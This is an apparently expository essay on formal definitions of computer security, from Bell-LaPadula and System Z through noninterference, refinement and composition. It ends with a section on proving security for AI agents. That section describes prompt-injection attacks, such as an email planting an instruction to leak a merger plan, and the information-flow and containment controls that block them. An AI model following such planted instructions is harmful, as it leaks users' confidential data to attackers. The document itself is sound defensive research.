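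Without that check, every rule still preserves "security" and the theorem still applies. The system is Bell and LaPadula's own design with one line left out, so nobody would call it bizarre, and the proof would not reveal the omission. The comparison also suggests that Bell and LaPadula's understanding of security went beyond their definition, since they put into the rule a protection that the definition didn't require.

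In the lecture slides *System Z*, Sandhu treats Bell and LaPadula's model as intuitively secure if tranquility covers both subjects and objects, so that their levels never change. Bell's strong form of tranquility fixes only the levels of objects, which still allows leaks. Sandhu describes a "low water mark" system in which files keep their classifications but a subject's level may fall, provided that it gives up read access to anything above its new level. Alice's editor can read the plan, close it, drop to Unclassified and write what it remembers into the memo. No file changes level and the system satisfies the Basic Security Theorem, but information leaks because programs keep data in memory and processor registers after they close a file.

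McLean had noticed the same difficulty, crediting it to Debbie Cooper, and he thought it made the star property hard to interpret. The property is stricter than necessary if programs retain no information, since it would be enough to stop a program from reading at a high level while writing at a low one. But if programs do retain information, letting them lower their current level at will is dangerous. He could make sense of the property only on the odd assumption that a program retains information until its level changes and then loses it.

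Weak tranquility has a different weakness, because its protection depends on who has the authority to change levels. If a designer gives that authority to all subjects, the Basic Z Rule complies with weak tranquility. Even raising a classification can cause a leak. Rushby reports a case, due to T. Taylor, in which a trusted program is copying one file into another at the same level. A second program raises the level of the source file and adds more sensitive material to it. The trusted program keeps copying and writes that material into the destination file, which is still at the lower level. A system can prevent this by refusing to change the level of any file in use, but only if the designer anticipates the problem.

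### Whether any definition by states could work

Bell objected to McLean's broader conclusion because "a single example does not justify a claim of universality". He was right about the argument as McLean presented it, since McLean wrote only that the general failure "should be clear".

A stronger argument compares System Z with a harmless system in the same state. After the four requests, every level in System Z is Unclassified and four accesses are open. A small office that has never held a secret could be in exactly the same state, with the same b, M and levels. The two differ in how they reached that state, which the state doesn't record. A definition that examines states one at a time must therefore either reject the harmless office or accept System Z.

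This argument covers the kind of state that Bell and LaPadula used, but not every possible kind. If each state also stored every file's original classification, a condition on single states could require the present label to match it. McLean's claim is therefore too broad as worded, although it holds for the formal model he was criticizing. Tranquility, the repair that Bell suggested, compares the levels before and after a step, so adding it to the 1976 definition would mean that security was no longer defined by single states alone.

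McLean admitted that his own alternative has problems too. Rules for actions aren't enough by themselves, because a system might start with Bob already reading the plan. So McLean's definition of a secure system had to use Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure state for the starting point. This left him with one hybrid definition instead of the two independent ones he had wanted to compare.

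The hybrid also permits a slower version of System Z. Suppose nobody has the plan open. An action that only lowers the plan's classification to Unclassified is secure under McLean's definition. If Bob then requests to read the plan, that action is also secure, because the levels now match and the clerk's mistaken entry in M permits it. McLean acknowledged that this freedom "can obviously lead to security breeches". He found both his own formal model and Bell and LaPadula's too lax about changes of level, partly because neither had a security officer to approve them.

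### The claim that the model is only a framework

One of two further defences in the 1986 exchange was that the eleven Multics rules are part of the definition, so System Z fails simply because it doesn't follow them. McLean found the 1976 report ambiguous on this point. It lists the rules among the model's three major facets, but it also describes them as "one specific solution" made for Multics. He compared the rules to one solution of an equation. The point (3, 4) lies five units from the origin because 3² + 4² = 25. Its coordinates add up to 7, but the coordinates of other points at that distance need not.

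If the rules were part of the definition, the three properties would also be redundant, since any system that follows the rules already has them. Good raised the practical difficulty that engineers who adapt the rules to a different machine need to know what the new rules must preserve. If the new rules must preserve more than a sequence of secure states, someone has to specify what else is required.

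The other defence was that the formal model is only a framework for describing systems and should not be used to judge whether they are secure. Bell defended a similar view two years later. McLean replied that the definition of a secure system would then have no obvious purpose, and that the computer security community did not see the model this way. He cited the 1983 edition of the Orange Book, which all but required developers to base formal design verification on a model of this type. It stated that such verification could effectively protect classified information, and that the star property is enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. McLean held that System Z disproves both statements.

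The evidence on how people used the model favours McLean. McLean (1990), in *The specification and modeling of computer security*, described it as the backbone of the evaluation process at the National Computer Security Center, the US body that assessed commercial computers against the Orange Book. The historians MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, call it the paradigmatic definition of security, though they add that it later lost its dominant role. Bell could fairly say that he had never claimed that much for the model, but a buyer who read the government's criteria would have found the stronger claim there.

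Official language became more cautious. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams, 1992), which the Center issued after Bell and LaPadula had both reviewed drafts, describes formal verification as giving "(partial) assurance" that a design meets its stated requirements. It credits Bell and LaPadula with formalizing a portion of the Defense Department's policy on disclosure. System Z would have been much less embarrassing if the Orange Book had used those words in 1983.

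### Faithful representation

Bell and McLean agreed on more than the tone of their papers suggests. Neither thought that the theorem justifies the definition, and both saw connecting the formal model to a real machine as a separate task. McLean's second problem was how to prove that a real system meets the definition. Bell thought a large part of that task was *faithful representation*, which means describing the system accurately before trying to usefully apply the theorem.

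His forward-observer example shows how he expected the work to go. A modeller writes down every transition in a new design, finds the Basic Z Rule among them, and thinks it odd that one step regrades every file. He asks the designer, "Is that what you meant?" She is either horrified and removes the rule, or she explains about the soldiers. In both cases the formal model is useful because it brings a strange feature to the attention of two people who can judge it, but their conversation settles whether the feature is acceptable. A tired modeller, or a program that checks only whether each rule preserves the three properties, would let the rule through without comment.

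A faithful model also has to cover enforcement. Good noted that proving a system maintains its permission matrix properly is of little use if the system does not enforce the matrix when somebody opens a file. He considered enforcement another omission from the accepted definition. Even with his preferred remedy, proofs about running systems, people would still have to decide what to prove.

### Definitions for particular applications

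McLean suggested that researchers should stop looking for a single definition of security, a "Platonic form" that all secure systems share. He proposed that there are several concepts of security, with only what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance to one another. In his view, researchers would do better to consider each application separately, where people's intuitions are more reliable, and define the concept of security relevant to it.

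McLean had already helped to do this in 1984, when he published a security model for military message systems with Carl Landwehr and Constance Heitmeyer. The model gave users roles, such as downgrader, and included a system security officer. In *The Algebra of Security*, McLean (1988) then built a general framework for models in which security levels may change. The framework also covers rules that require several people to act together, which he considers necessary for discretionary controls in industry.

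Good similarly proposed starting with small questions, such as what makes a message system, an encryption box or even a cable secure, and building a library of definitions that later projects could reuse. A requirement met his test if a competent professional could study it for a reasonably short time and agree that a system built to it would be secure enough for its particular purpose. Neither of his group's two proved systems, the Encrypted Packet Interface and the Message Flow Modulator, used the definition based on sequences of states.

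When every product has its own definition of security, two certificates that both contain the word "secure" may have little in common, and a buyer has to read the definitions to compare them. But a single shared definition leaves these differences in place and makes them harder to see. For the forward observers' computer, a sensible definition would require the machine to overwrite a file's contents before lowering its classification, so the formal model would have to represent contents. For a headquarters archive, it might require a named officer to review the file and approve the change first. System Z fails both definitions. The forward observers' computer, which erases everything at the press of a button, meets only the first.

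## Noninterference, refinement and composition

Bell and LaPadula defined security by listing the accesses that a system may allow. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed defining it by what people can learn. If Alice works with secrets and Bob has no clearance, the system is secure when nothing Alice does affects what Bob sees. They called this property *noninterference*. The definition doesn't refer to files, access modes or permission matrices, so designers can choose how to enforce it.

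### The purge definition

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a compact version of noninterference. A system starts in state s₀. When a user submits an action a in state s, the system returns output(s, a) and moves to state step(s, a). Running a sequence of actions α from state s leaves the system in state run(s, α). Each action belongs to a *domain*, dom(a), such as "Secret users". The policy is a relation between domains, where u ⇝ v means u may interfere with v. In the example, Bob ⇝ Alice holds but Alice ⇝ Bob does not.

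The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action whose domain may not interfere with v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

In words, whenever Bob enters a command, he gets the reply he would have got if Alice had never touched the machine.

Nobody can check every sequence, so Goguen and Meseguer also supplied an *unwinding theorem*, which reduces the proof to single steps. For each domain u, the prover chooses which states look the same to u, written s ~ᵤ t. (This must be an equivalence relation.) Three conditions then guarantee noninterference:

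- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to the domain that submits an action, the action returns the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a) for every action a.
- **Local respect:** if dom(a) may not interfere with u, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a).

The argument compares two copies of the machine that start in the same state. One receives the full sequence of actions, and the other receives the same sequence without Alice's actions. Step consistency ensures that the copies still look alike to Bob after any action they both receive. Local respect ensures that Alice's actions, which only one copy receives, change nothing Bob can see. The copies therefore look alike to Bob at the end, and output consistency ensures that he gets the same reply from both.

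The unwinding theorem, like the Basic Security Theorem, is proved by induction over steps, but its conclusion differs much more from its conditions. Rushby also proved a converse, that every system satisfying the purge definition has relations that meet all three conditions. Noninterference therefore has the two separate characterizations of security that McLean had wanted, and they provably agree.

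### System Z with fixed labels

Suppose Alice types "attack on Tuesday" into an empty war plan, and Bob then asks to read it. System Z lowers every security level and grants his request, so he sees the words. If Alice's action is purged, he sees an empty file instead. System Z fails noninterference because the two replies differ.

System Z still fails noninterference despite the relabelling because the policy permanently puts Alice's actions in the Secret domain. The labels that System Z changes are part of the machine's internal state. If the policy's labels changed with them, Alice and Bob would soon be in the same domain, there would be nothing to purge, and System Z would pass again.

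Which unwinding condition fails depends on whether the plan's contents count as part of what Bob sees. If they do, Alice's typing changes his view, which violates local respect. If they don't, two states with different plans look the same to Bob but give him different replies, which violates output consistency. Rule 11 without its second check fails even more simply, because Bob's request to open the plan changes from refused to granted when Alice's editor relabels it, whatever the plan contains.

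Rushby showed that the older rules are still useful for enforcing the new definition. If labels never change and the hardware limits what programs observe and alter, the simple security and star properties imply noninterference. He argued that Bell and LaPadula's formulation had weaknesses because it never defined "observe" and "alter" and didn't treat the access tables as objects, so information could flow through changes to the tables. For systems whose tables change, he recommended checking each rule directly against the unwinding theorem.

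### Observers, labels and outputs

Noninterference is a better definition, but a modeller still has to decide what the domains, actions and outputs are, and the initial state is easy to get wrong. In the earlier table of four requests, the war plan was on the machine from the start. If Alice reads it and then Bob reads it, purging her action does not change what Bob sees, because System Z would have let him read it anyway. The definition protects information about Alice's actions but not data already stored. A machine that published every file loaded at installation and isolated everything typed afterwards would therefore satisfy the purge definition. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explicitly states the necessary assumption that all sensitive information enters as labelled inputs.

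Noninterference also depends on correct labels in the office assistant. It catches the failure that the assistant's checker missed, because a summary of the merger plan in new words still depends on the plan. But if a colleague pastes the merger terms into a message that the formal model treats as a public input, the purge leaves the message in place and the proof doesn't cover the terms. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* concludes that a proper treatment of causes also requires modellers to count programs as explicit inputs to the system.

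The modeller also chooses which outputs Bob can observe. If output(s, a) contains the text of a reply but not the time it took, the theorem does not cover timing. Barthe describes a policy for cryptographic code that covers some timing leaks by assuming that an attacker learns the condition at every branch and the address of every memory access. Some versions assume the attacker also learns the sizes of the numbers in arithmetic instructions whose running time varies. A program that satisfies only the version without this addition can still reveal a key through the time a division takes.

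### Necessary exceptions

Strict noninterference forbids some systems that people need. An encrypted message depends on its plaintext, so a machine that encrypts secrets and sends the ciphertext over a public network violates noninterference. In Rushby's example, an encryption controller receives plaintext messages on its Red side and sends them out from its Black side. The message bodies pass through an encryption device, but the headers bypass it because the network has to read them. A policy that forbids Red from interfering with Black blocks every message, while a policy that allows it also lets the controller send plaintext directly.

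Haigh and Young found a satisfactory definition after Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt failed. They purge a Red action only if no permitted intermediary acts after it. A Red message that never reaches the encryption device or the bypass must therefore make no difference to Black. The same definition covers *declassification*, a deliberate exception that lowers the secrecy of data, such as an officer approving a report for release. Noninterference can also protect integrity, by requiring that untrusted data make no difference to trusted data. The corresponding exception, *endorsement*, raises the trust placed in data after some check.

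These exceptions leave part of the problem outside the theorem, as trusted subjects did for Bell and LaPadula. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption device and the bypass must do is a separate problem. An encryption device that copied its input without encrypting it would satisfy the policy. Once the releasing officer acts, the definition also allows everything Alice did beforehand to influence Bob, even if the officer meant to release only one paragraph.

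### The refinement paradox

Engineers usually prove a property of an abstract design and then fill in the details. A more concrete description *refines* the design if it allows only behavior that the design allows. Many properties of a design also hold for its refinements. For example, if no run of the design opens a forbidden file, no run of a refinement does either.

Secrecy can be lost on the way. Consider a design that holds a secret bit h and outputs a bit o, with no restriction on how the system chooses o. Writing each run as (h, o), the design allows four:

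(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1).

Whatever Bob sees under the design, the secret could be either 0 or 1, so he learns nothing about it. A programmer implementing the design has to produce some output and copies h into o. The program has two possible runs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The design allows both, so the program is a correct refinement, but Bob can now read the secret from the output.

This is Jacob's refinement paradox. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contains a close variant in which the design may output 0, 1 or the secret. In the version above, four deterministic programs refine the design. Two always give the same output and are harmless, while the other two output h or its opposite, which reveals the secret completely.

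The trouble is that "any bit" can mean either that the machine picks a bit at random or that the designer doesn't care which bit comes out. Designers often leave choices open in the second sense. For example, a specification might allow any value in the unused bytes at the end of a network packet, and a programmer might then leave in them whatever was last in memory, which could be a password.

The paradox affects the step from design to code in the five-premise argument. If "the code matches the design" means ordinary refinement, the code can match a provably secure design and still leak information. Barthe makes the same point about compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The usual definition of a correct compiler relies on refinement, which does not preserve security properties, and researchers have documented compilers that fail to preserve them.

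A modeller who cannot predict an AI agent's language model may reasonably represent it as a component that can output anything. This assumption is cautious if the aim is to stop forbidden tool calls, but not if "secure" means only that every secret is compatible with what an unauthorised observer sees, because the real language model's output depends on the confidential files it has processed.

### Hyperproperties

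In the bit example, no single run reveals the leak. Both the leaking program and a harmless program that always outputs 1 can produce the run (1, 1), so an inspector who sees only that run can't tell which program produced it.

Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory around this difference. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. Bell and LaPadula's access rules are trace properties because a single forbidden access makes a run unacceptable. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run may be acceptable if most are fast.

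The secrecy of the bit cannot be a trace property, because no set of acceptable runs can define it. If one could, all four runs of the original design would be in the set, since that design keeps the bit secret. The copying program has only runs from those four, so it would also count as keeping the bit secret, but it leaks the bit.

Checking runs one by one therefore cannot establish noninterference, even if a tester checks them all. A monitor that watches a single run can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Any violation is visible within one run. The rule keeps file contents off the network, but it would also stop the office assistant from emailing a lunch invitation after opening a file.

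Provers can avoid this loss by comparing runs. Some information-flow properties are *2-safety* properties, meaning that two finite runs are enough to expose any violation. To prove one, a verifier can build a combined system that runs two copies of the original, then use ordinary induction to show that the copies never reach a forbidden pair of states. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same method, with k copies, works for properties whose violations involve at most k runs. The combined system grows quickly as k increases. A system with a thousand states has a million pairs of states and a billion triples.

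### Connecting two secure systems

The parts of a large system often come from different suppliers, and a buyer would like to infer the security of the whole from the parts' certificates. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that this inference can fail.

His example uses *generalized noninterference*, which also covers systems that make arbitrary choices. It requires that for any two possible runs there is a third, with the Secret inputs of one and the Unclassified inputs and outputs of the other. Bob then can't rule out anything Alice might have typed.

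*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) describes the example. Component A receives Secret messages and answers each with a Secret message. Bob may also send A the Unclassified command "cancel", which A eventually passes on. If A has no unanswered Secret message when it passes the command on, it may, but need not, send Bob the notice "nothing to cancel". Component B is similar, except that it doesn't pass the command on, and it may send its notice only if it has no unanswered message when the command arrives.

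Each component is secure on its own because Bob can't tell from the notice whether Alice sent any messages. If he receives it, she may have sent any number of messages, all of which have been answered. If he doesn't, she may have sent none and the component may have omitted the notice.

Suppose the two components are connected so that A sends its Secret answers and the "cancel" command to B, and B sends its Secret answers back to A as new messages. A single message from Alice will then pass back and forth between them forever. Assuming that transmission is instantaneous, at least one component has an unanswered message at every moment, even when "cancel" passes from A to B, and that component can't send its notice. So if Bob receives both notices, he knows that Alice has sent nothing.

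McLean also calculated how much a Trojan horse could transmit this way. Suppose each component sends its notice half the times it is allowed to, and a bouncing message is equally likely to be at A or B.

| Notices that Bob receives | Alice has sent nothing | Alice has sent a message |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| A's only | 25% | 25% |
| B's only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

This channel can carry roughly a sixth of a bit per "cancel", so an eight-bit character takes about fifty of them, which a program can send quickly. The leak can come entirely from connecting the components. If each one, used alone, answers messages faster than the Trojan horse can send them, neither reveals anything.

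McLean identified feedback as the cause. He proved that generalized noninterference is preserved when one component feeds another and receives nothing back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) likewise proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback. With feedback, each component's outputs must match the other's inputs, which rules out some runs of the combined system. Generalized noninterference can fail if it requires those runs to be possible. It failed in the bit example for the same reason, except that a programmer removed the runs.

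Feedback is hard to avoid in an office, where an email assistant and a calendar assistant may repeatedly respond to each other. Security definitions written after the 1980s can also fail to compose. Practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce a form of noninterference that ignores leaks through a program's failure to make progress. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two systems with this property can form an insecure system when they run in parallel with fair turns.

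### Repairs and their costs

McCullough's solution was a stronger definition called *restrictiveness*. Roughly, a Secret input at any point must not change which Unclassified behaviour is possible from then on. Component B fails this test because a Secret message arriving just before "cancel" removes its option to send the notice. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as composable, meaning that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. Brackin and colleagues built their Romulus design tools on this definition. However, it is more complicated than its rivals and rules out components like B that leak nothing by themselves. It also does not resolve the refinement paradox, since it still depends on certain runs being possible.

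McLean proposed a simpler property, *separability*, under which any possible Secret history can occur alongside any possible Unclassified one. It still holds when systems are connected with feedback, but only systems in which Unclassified activity never affects Secret activity can satisfy it. This rules out ordinary features such as logging what Bob does and sending the log to a cleared security officer.

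Refinement is easier to handle if designers remove the arbitrary choices that Bob can see. *Observational determinism* requires that two runs that start in states that look the same to Bob continue to look the same to him. Removing runs can't create a new pair that violates this, so every refinement of a secure design is secure. The bit design fails this requirement because (0, 0) and (0, 1) start alike and then differ, so the designer has to settle how to choose the output before anyone writes code.

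Observational determinism is probably the most attractive repair for a small component, but it excludes some harmless systems. For example, it rules out a scheduler, which decides which program runs next, if Bob can observe its choices, even when those choices have nothing to do with any secret. One published version also permits leaks through whether a program finishes, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal a secret bit by hanging whenever the bit is 1.

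The remaining option is to keep the weaker definition and restrict how engineers may refine a design. McLean gave conditions for this. In the bit example, they require an implementer who removes (0, 1) to also remove (1, 1), so that an output of 1 is possible for both secrets or for neither. He called such conditions very restrictive in general, and checking them requires detailed knowledge of what the system does. Splitting a component into smaller parts raises a similar problem. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) examines when that kind of refinement is sound under several definitions of information-flow security.

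For compilers, researchers have tried requiring *full abstraction*, under which two source programs are indistinguishable exactly when their compiled versions are. But Barthe reports that Patrignani and Garg found a fully abstract compiler that does not preserve confidentiality, and that they proposed a stronger criterion. A developer who wants a guarantee of this kind needs a compiler with its own security proof, and has to extend that proof whenever someone adds an optimization.

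## Security theorems for AI agents

Nobody knows how to prove much about a language model directly, so researchers working on AI agents prove theorems about the ordinary software around the model and assume the model could output anything.

### Treating the output as arbitrary

Most of this work responds to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page and the language model follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can train the model to resist such instructions, or filter what it reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, object that these defences are probabilistic, so they might catch an attack but can't guarantee it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, sort safety methods by what they cover. Neither adversarial testing nor training covers everything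 an attacker might write, because testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried and training covers, at best, the range of inputs that developers expected.

Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or on behalf of an attacker. A proof that follows this rule has to cover every possible output of the AI model, even if an attacker controls the model completely. Such a proof remains valid when a company replaces the model with a newer one, as long as the surrounding software stays the same. But it can't show that the agent does its job well, since a model that produced only gibberish would satisfy the same theorem.

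### Following labels through the office assistant

*Information-flow control* labels everything an agent takes in, carries those labels over to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call to decide whether to allow the call.

In the version that Costa and colleagues use, a label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it:

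(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (the less trusted of i₁ and i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

Suppose Alice asks the office assistant to answer an email from Bob, who works for an outside supplier and wants a delivery date. The email contains a planted instruction to include the merger plan in the reply. Only Alice and her colleague Carol may read that plan.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterwards |
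|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the task | trusted, anyone | trusted, anyone |
| The assistant reads Bob's email | untrusted, {Alice, Bob} | untrusted, {Alice, Bob} |
| The assistant opens the merger plan | trusted, {Alice, Carol} | untrusted, {Alice} |
| The language model drafts a reply to Bob | untrusted, {Alice} | untrusted, {Alice} |

Before sending the reply, the software checks it against two policies. The first permits a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The reply fails because the language model wrote it after reading Bob's email, which is untrusted. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The reply also fails this policy because Bob is not in {Alice}, the set of permitted readers.

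These labels would also have caught the merger summary that the earlier checker let through, because a draft inherits the restrictions on everything the language model was given, even if the wording changes completely.

These restrictions spread to harmless messages. Under the first policy, the assistant can't answer Bob once it has read his email, even just to give a delivery date. If the company uses only the second policy, the assistant can reply before it opens the merger plan but not afterwards. Bell and LaPadula's system blocked Alice's harmless note about lunch for much the same reason. The designs below differ mainly in how they keep the restrictions from spreading to everything.

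### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading untrusted content. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model processes untrusted content, such as an email, and must return its answers in a fixed format. The email can therefore affect the values the program handles, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks a policy before every tool call.

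CaMeL came without a security theorem. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that the evidence for its safeguards is benchmark performance, and recommend proving noninterference. They also note that CaMeL assumes a benign user prompt and does not cover indirect signals such as timing. They report that it succeeds on 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging, with attacks planted in the data.

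Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has a formal model. When a tool returns data that would tighten the conversation's label, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning language model only the variable's name. If Alice asks for a summary of Bob's email to go to Carol, the planner calls a second, isolated language model to summarize the variable's contents. The planner then sends Carol the summary without reading it. Untrusted text influences the summary but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. The summary could still be wrong, because Bob's email might have distorted the isolated model's output.

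Some tasks depend on what the email says. If Alice wants a calendar entry only when Bob has asked for a meeting, the planner has to find out whether he has. Fides can restrict the isolated language model to a yes-or-no answer, and the policy may then endorse that answer, which lets the planner act on it. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack, which is a reasonable judgement but not part of any proof.

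The property they establish is called *explicit secrecy*. Suppose that the steps of a run change the stored data according to a function g. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two sets of stored data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Explicit secrecy requires that if the agent carried out the same steps on different secrets, the public data would come out the same. It ignores what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an assistant books a large meeting room only when a merger is going ahead, the booking reveals something about the merger. Explicit secrecy permits this, but noninterference would not. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially mean banning every tool that may write public data once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets.

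Read literally, the definition is weaker still. It treats the planner's memory and the latest message as part of the program, so it holds the text of an outgoing email fixed even if the language model copied that text from the merger plan. The label checks in Fides do cover such copying, so in this respect the mechanism protects more than the formal property requires. Anyone assessing the product from the property alone would underestimate this protection.

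The proof also assumes that the language model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same conversation. Commercial language models usually pick their words partly at random, but one can still treat the random choices as fixed in advance and apply the argument to each possible set of choices.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

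| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Policy checks cut the ordinary agent's average success across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and Fides recovered about 8 percentage points on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks roughly doubled. Fides did worse in the travel setting because the policies there already allowed many tools to act on untrusted data, so hiding the data brought no benefit and made planning harder.

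In the same tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against Fides with checks. The zero excludes a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successes but that broke no policy, such as an attack that only altered some text. It also depends on how the researchers assigned labels, since they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but an office that installs Fides won't know in advance where attacks will arrive.

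Microsoft has since added experimental support for these labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and to its Agent Framework for developers. The support in Copilot CLI doesn't yet cover all tools.

### A theorem for language models that answer at random

The LLMbda calculus, first released in February 2026, goes further than Fides because its theorem directly covers random answers and also covers leaks through the agent's choice of steps. LLMbda is a small programming language, based on the lambda calculus, in which developers write the agent. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. The interpreter, which runs the program, also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. If the program books the meeting room because of something in the merger plan, the booking counts as secret too.

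The theorem is a form of noninterference. It concerns two starting points that look the same to Bob, such as one in which the merger is going ahead and one in which it isn't. The outcomes Bob might see have probabilities μ from the first starting point and ν from the second. Either set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. A run that the software halts for breaking a policy also counts as unfinished.

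Two such lists of probabilities are *compatible* if there is a third list, ω, that adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both for every outcome. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are always compatible. Suppose Bob sees the following:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger going ahead (μ) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| No merger (ν) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Smallest possible ω | 50% | 50% | |

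Here ω adds up to 100%, so μ and ν are compatible. The theorem rules out Bob seeing "yes" 80% of the time with a merger and 20% without one, and "no" the rest of the time, because ω would then have to add up to at least 160%. When every run finishes, compatible lists must be identical, so Bob learns nothing. When some runs don't finish, the distance between the lists, ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all outcomes q, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table both figures are 15%.

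As with Jif, a secret may therefore still affect whether a run finishes. A company that connected two LLMbda agents as separate programs would therefore need a further argument that the pair is secure.

The theorem's only assumption about the language model is that the probability of each answer depends solely on the conversation so far. It does not require the model to behave well. A hosted model would break the assumption if it remembered other customers' conversations or if its provider updated it in the middle of a task.

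LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker puts in that data. No comparable theorem protects against misplaced trust. Once a program endorses a payment instruction from an email, the software treats the instruction as trusted, even if an attacker wrote it.

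Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified these theorems. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and the theorems apply to that same interpreter, which removes one common gap between a formal model and the code that runs. Two other gaps remain. The proof does not cover the network connection to the language model, and the formal model assumes that all data sources are inside the program. In the tests, the bank was a simulation written in LLMbda.

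An LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with all checks on. In reruns with the same language model, CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, and the 95% confidence interval around the 75% is about ±19 percentage points. The LLMbda agent clearly did better than CaMeL with checks, but its lead over CaMeL without checks could be due to chance.

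The LLMbda agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs across three language models. In both failures the agent had endorsed the untrusted content, so neither violated the theorem. Not all of the successes were due to the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never have contained, so any agent that plans before reading untrusted data would normally resist it, even without labels.

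### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney prove a limit on the effects an agent can have, rather than tracking information. In their formal model, the AI model submits an *action*, such as a request to email a draft to a certain address. The surrounding software, which they call the containment layer, responds with an *event*, which in this case is either sending the email or doing nothing. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which combinations of the state s before the step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ afterwards are acceptable. For the office assistant, Π might require that whenever e is a sent email, the recipient is inside the organization.

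These theorems represent the AI model as an *unconstrained oracle*. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, this is a procedure that declares its return type but contains no code. Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every value of that type.

The proof uses two descriptions of the containment layer. M is an abstract model of safe behaviour, and I is a more detailed model of how the software operates. I *refines* M if there is a relation between their states, and another between their events, such that:

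- **R1 (start):** the initial states of M and I are related.
- **R2 (steps):** whenever the current states are related and I can respond to an action a with some event and a new state, M can respond to the same a with a related event and a related new state.
- **R3 (policy):** for every pair of steps matched in this way, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy.

**Soundness theorem.** If M satisfies its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies its policy at every step, whatever the AI model does.

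The proof starts with any run of I. By R1, the two systems start in related states. By R2 and induction, each step of I has a matching step of M with the same action. These matching steps form a run of M, which satisfies M's policy at every step by assumption. R3 then carries the result back to I. If the AI model answers at random, the same argument applies with the answers it gave held fixed.

As with the Basic Security Theorem, the hard part is showing that a particular program meets the conditions. Because Π checks each step separately, the refinement paradox doesn't apply, but such a policy also can't express noninterference. It can stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses, but if the company allows emails to suppliers, the policy can't establish that their wording is independent of the merger plan.

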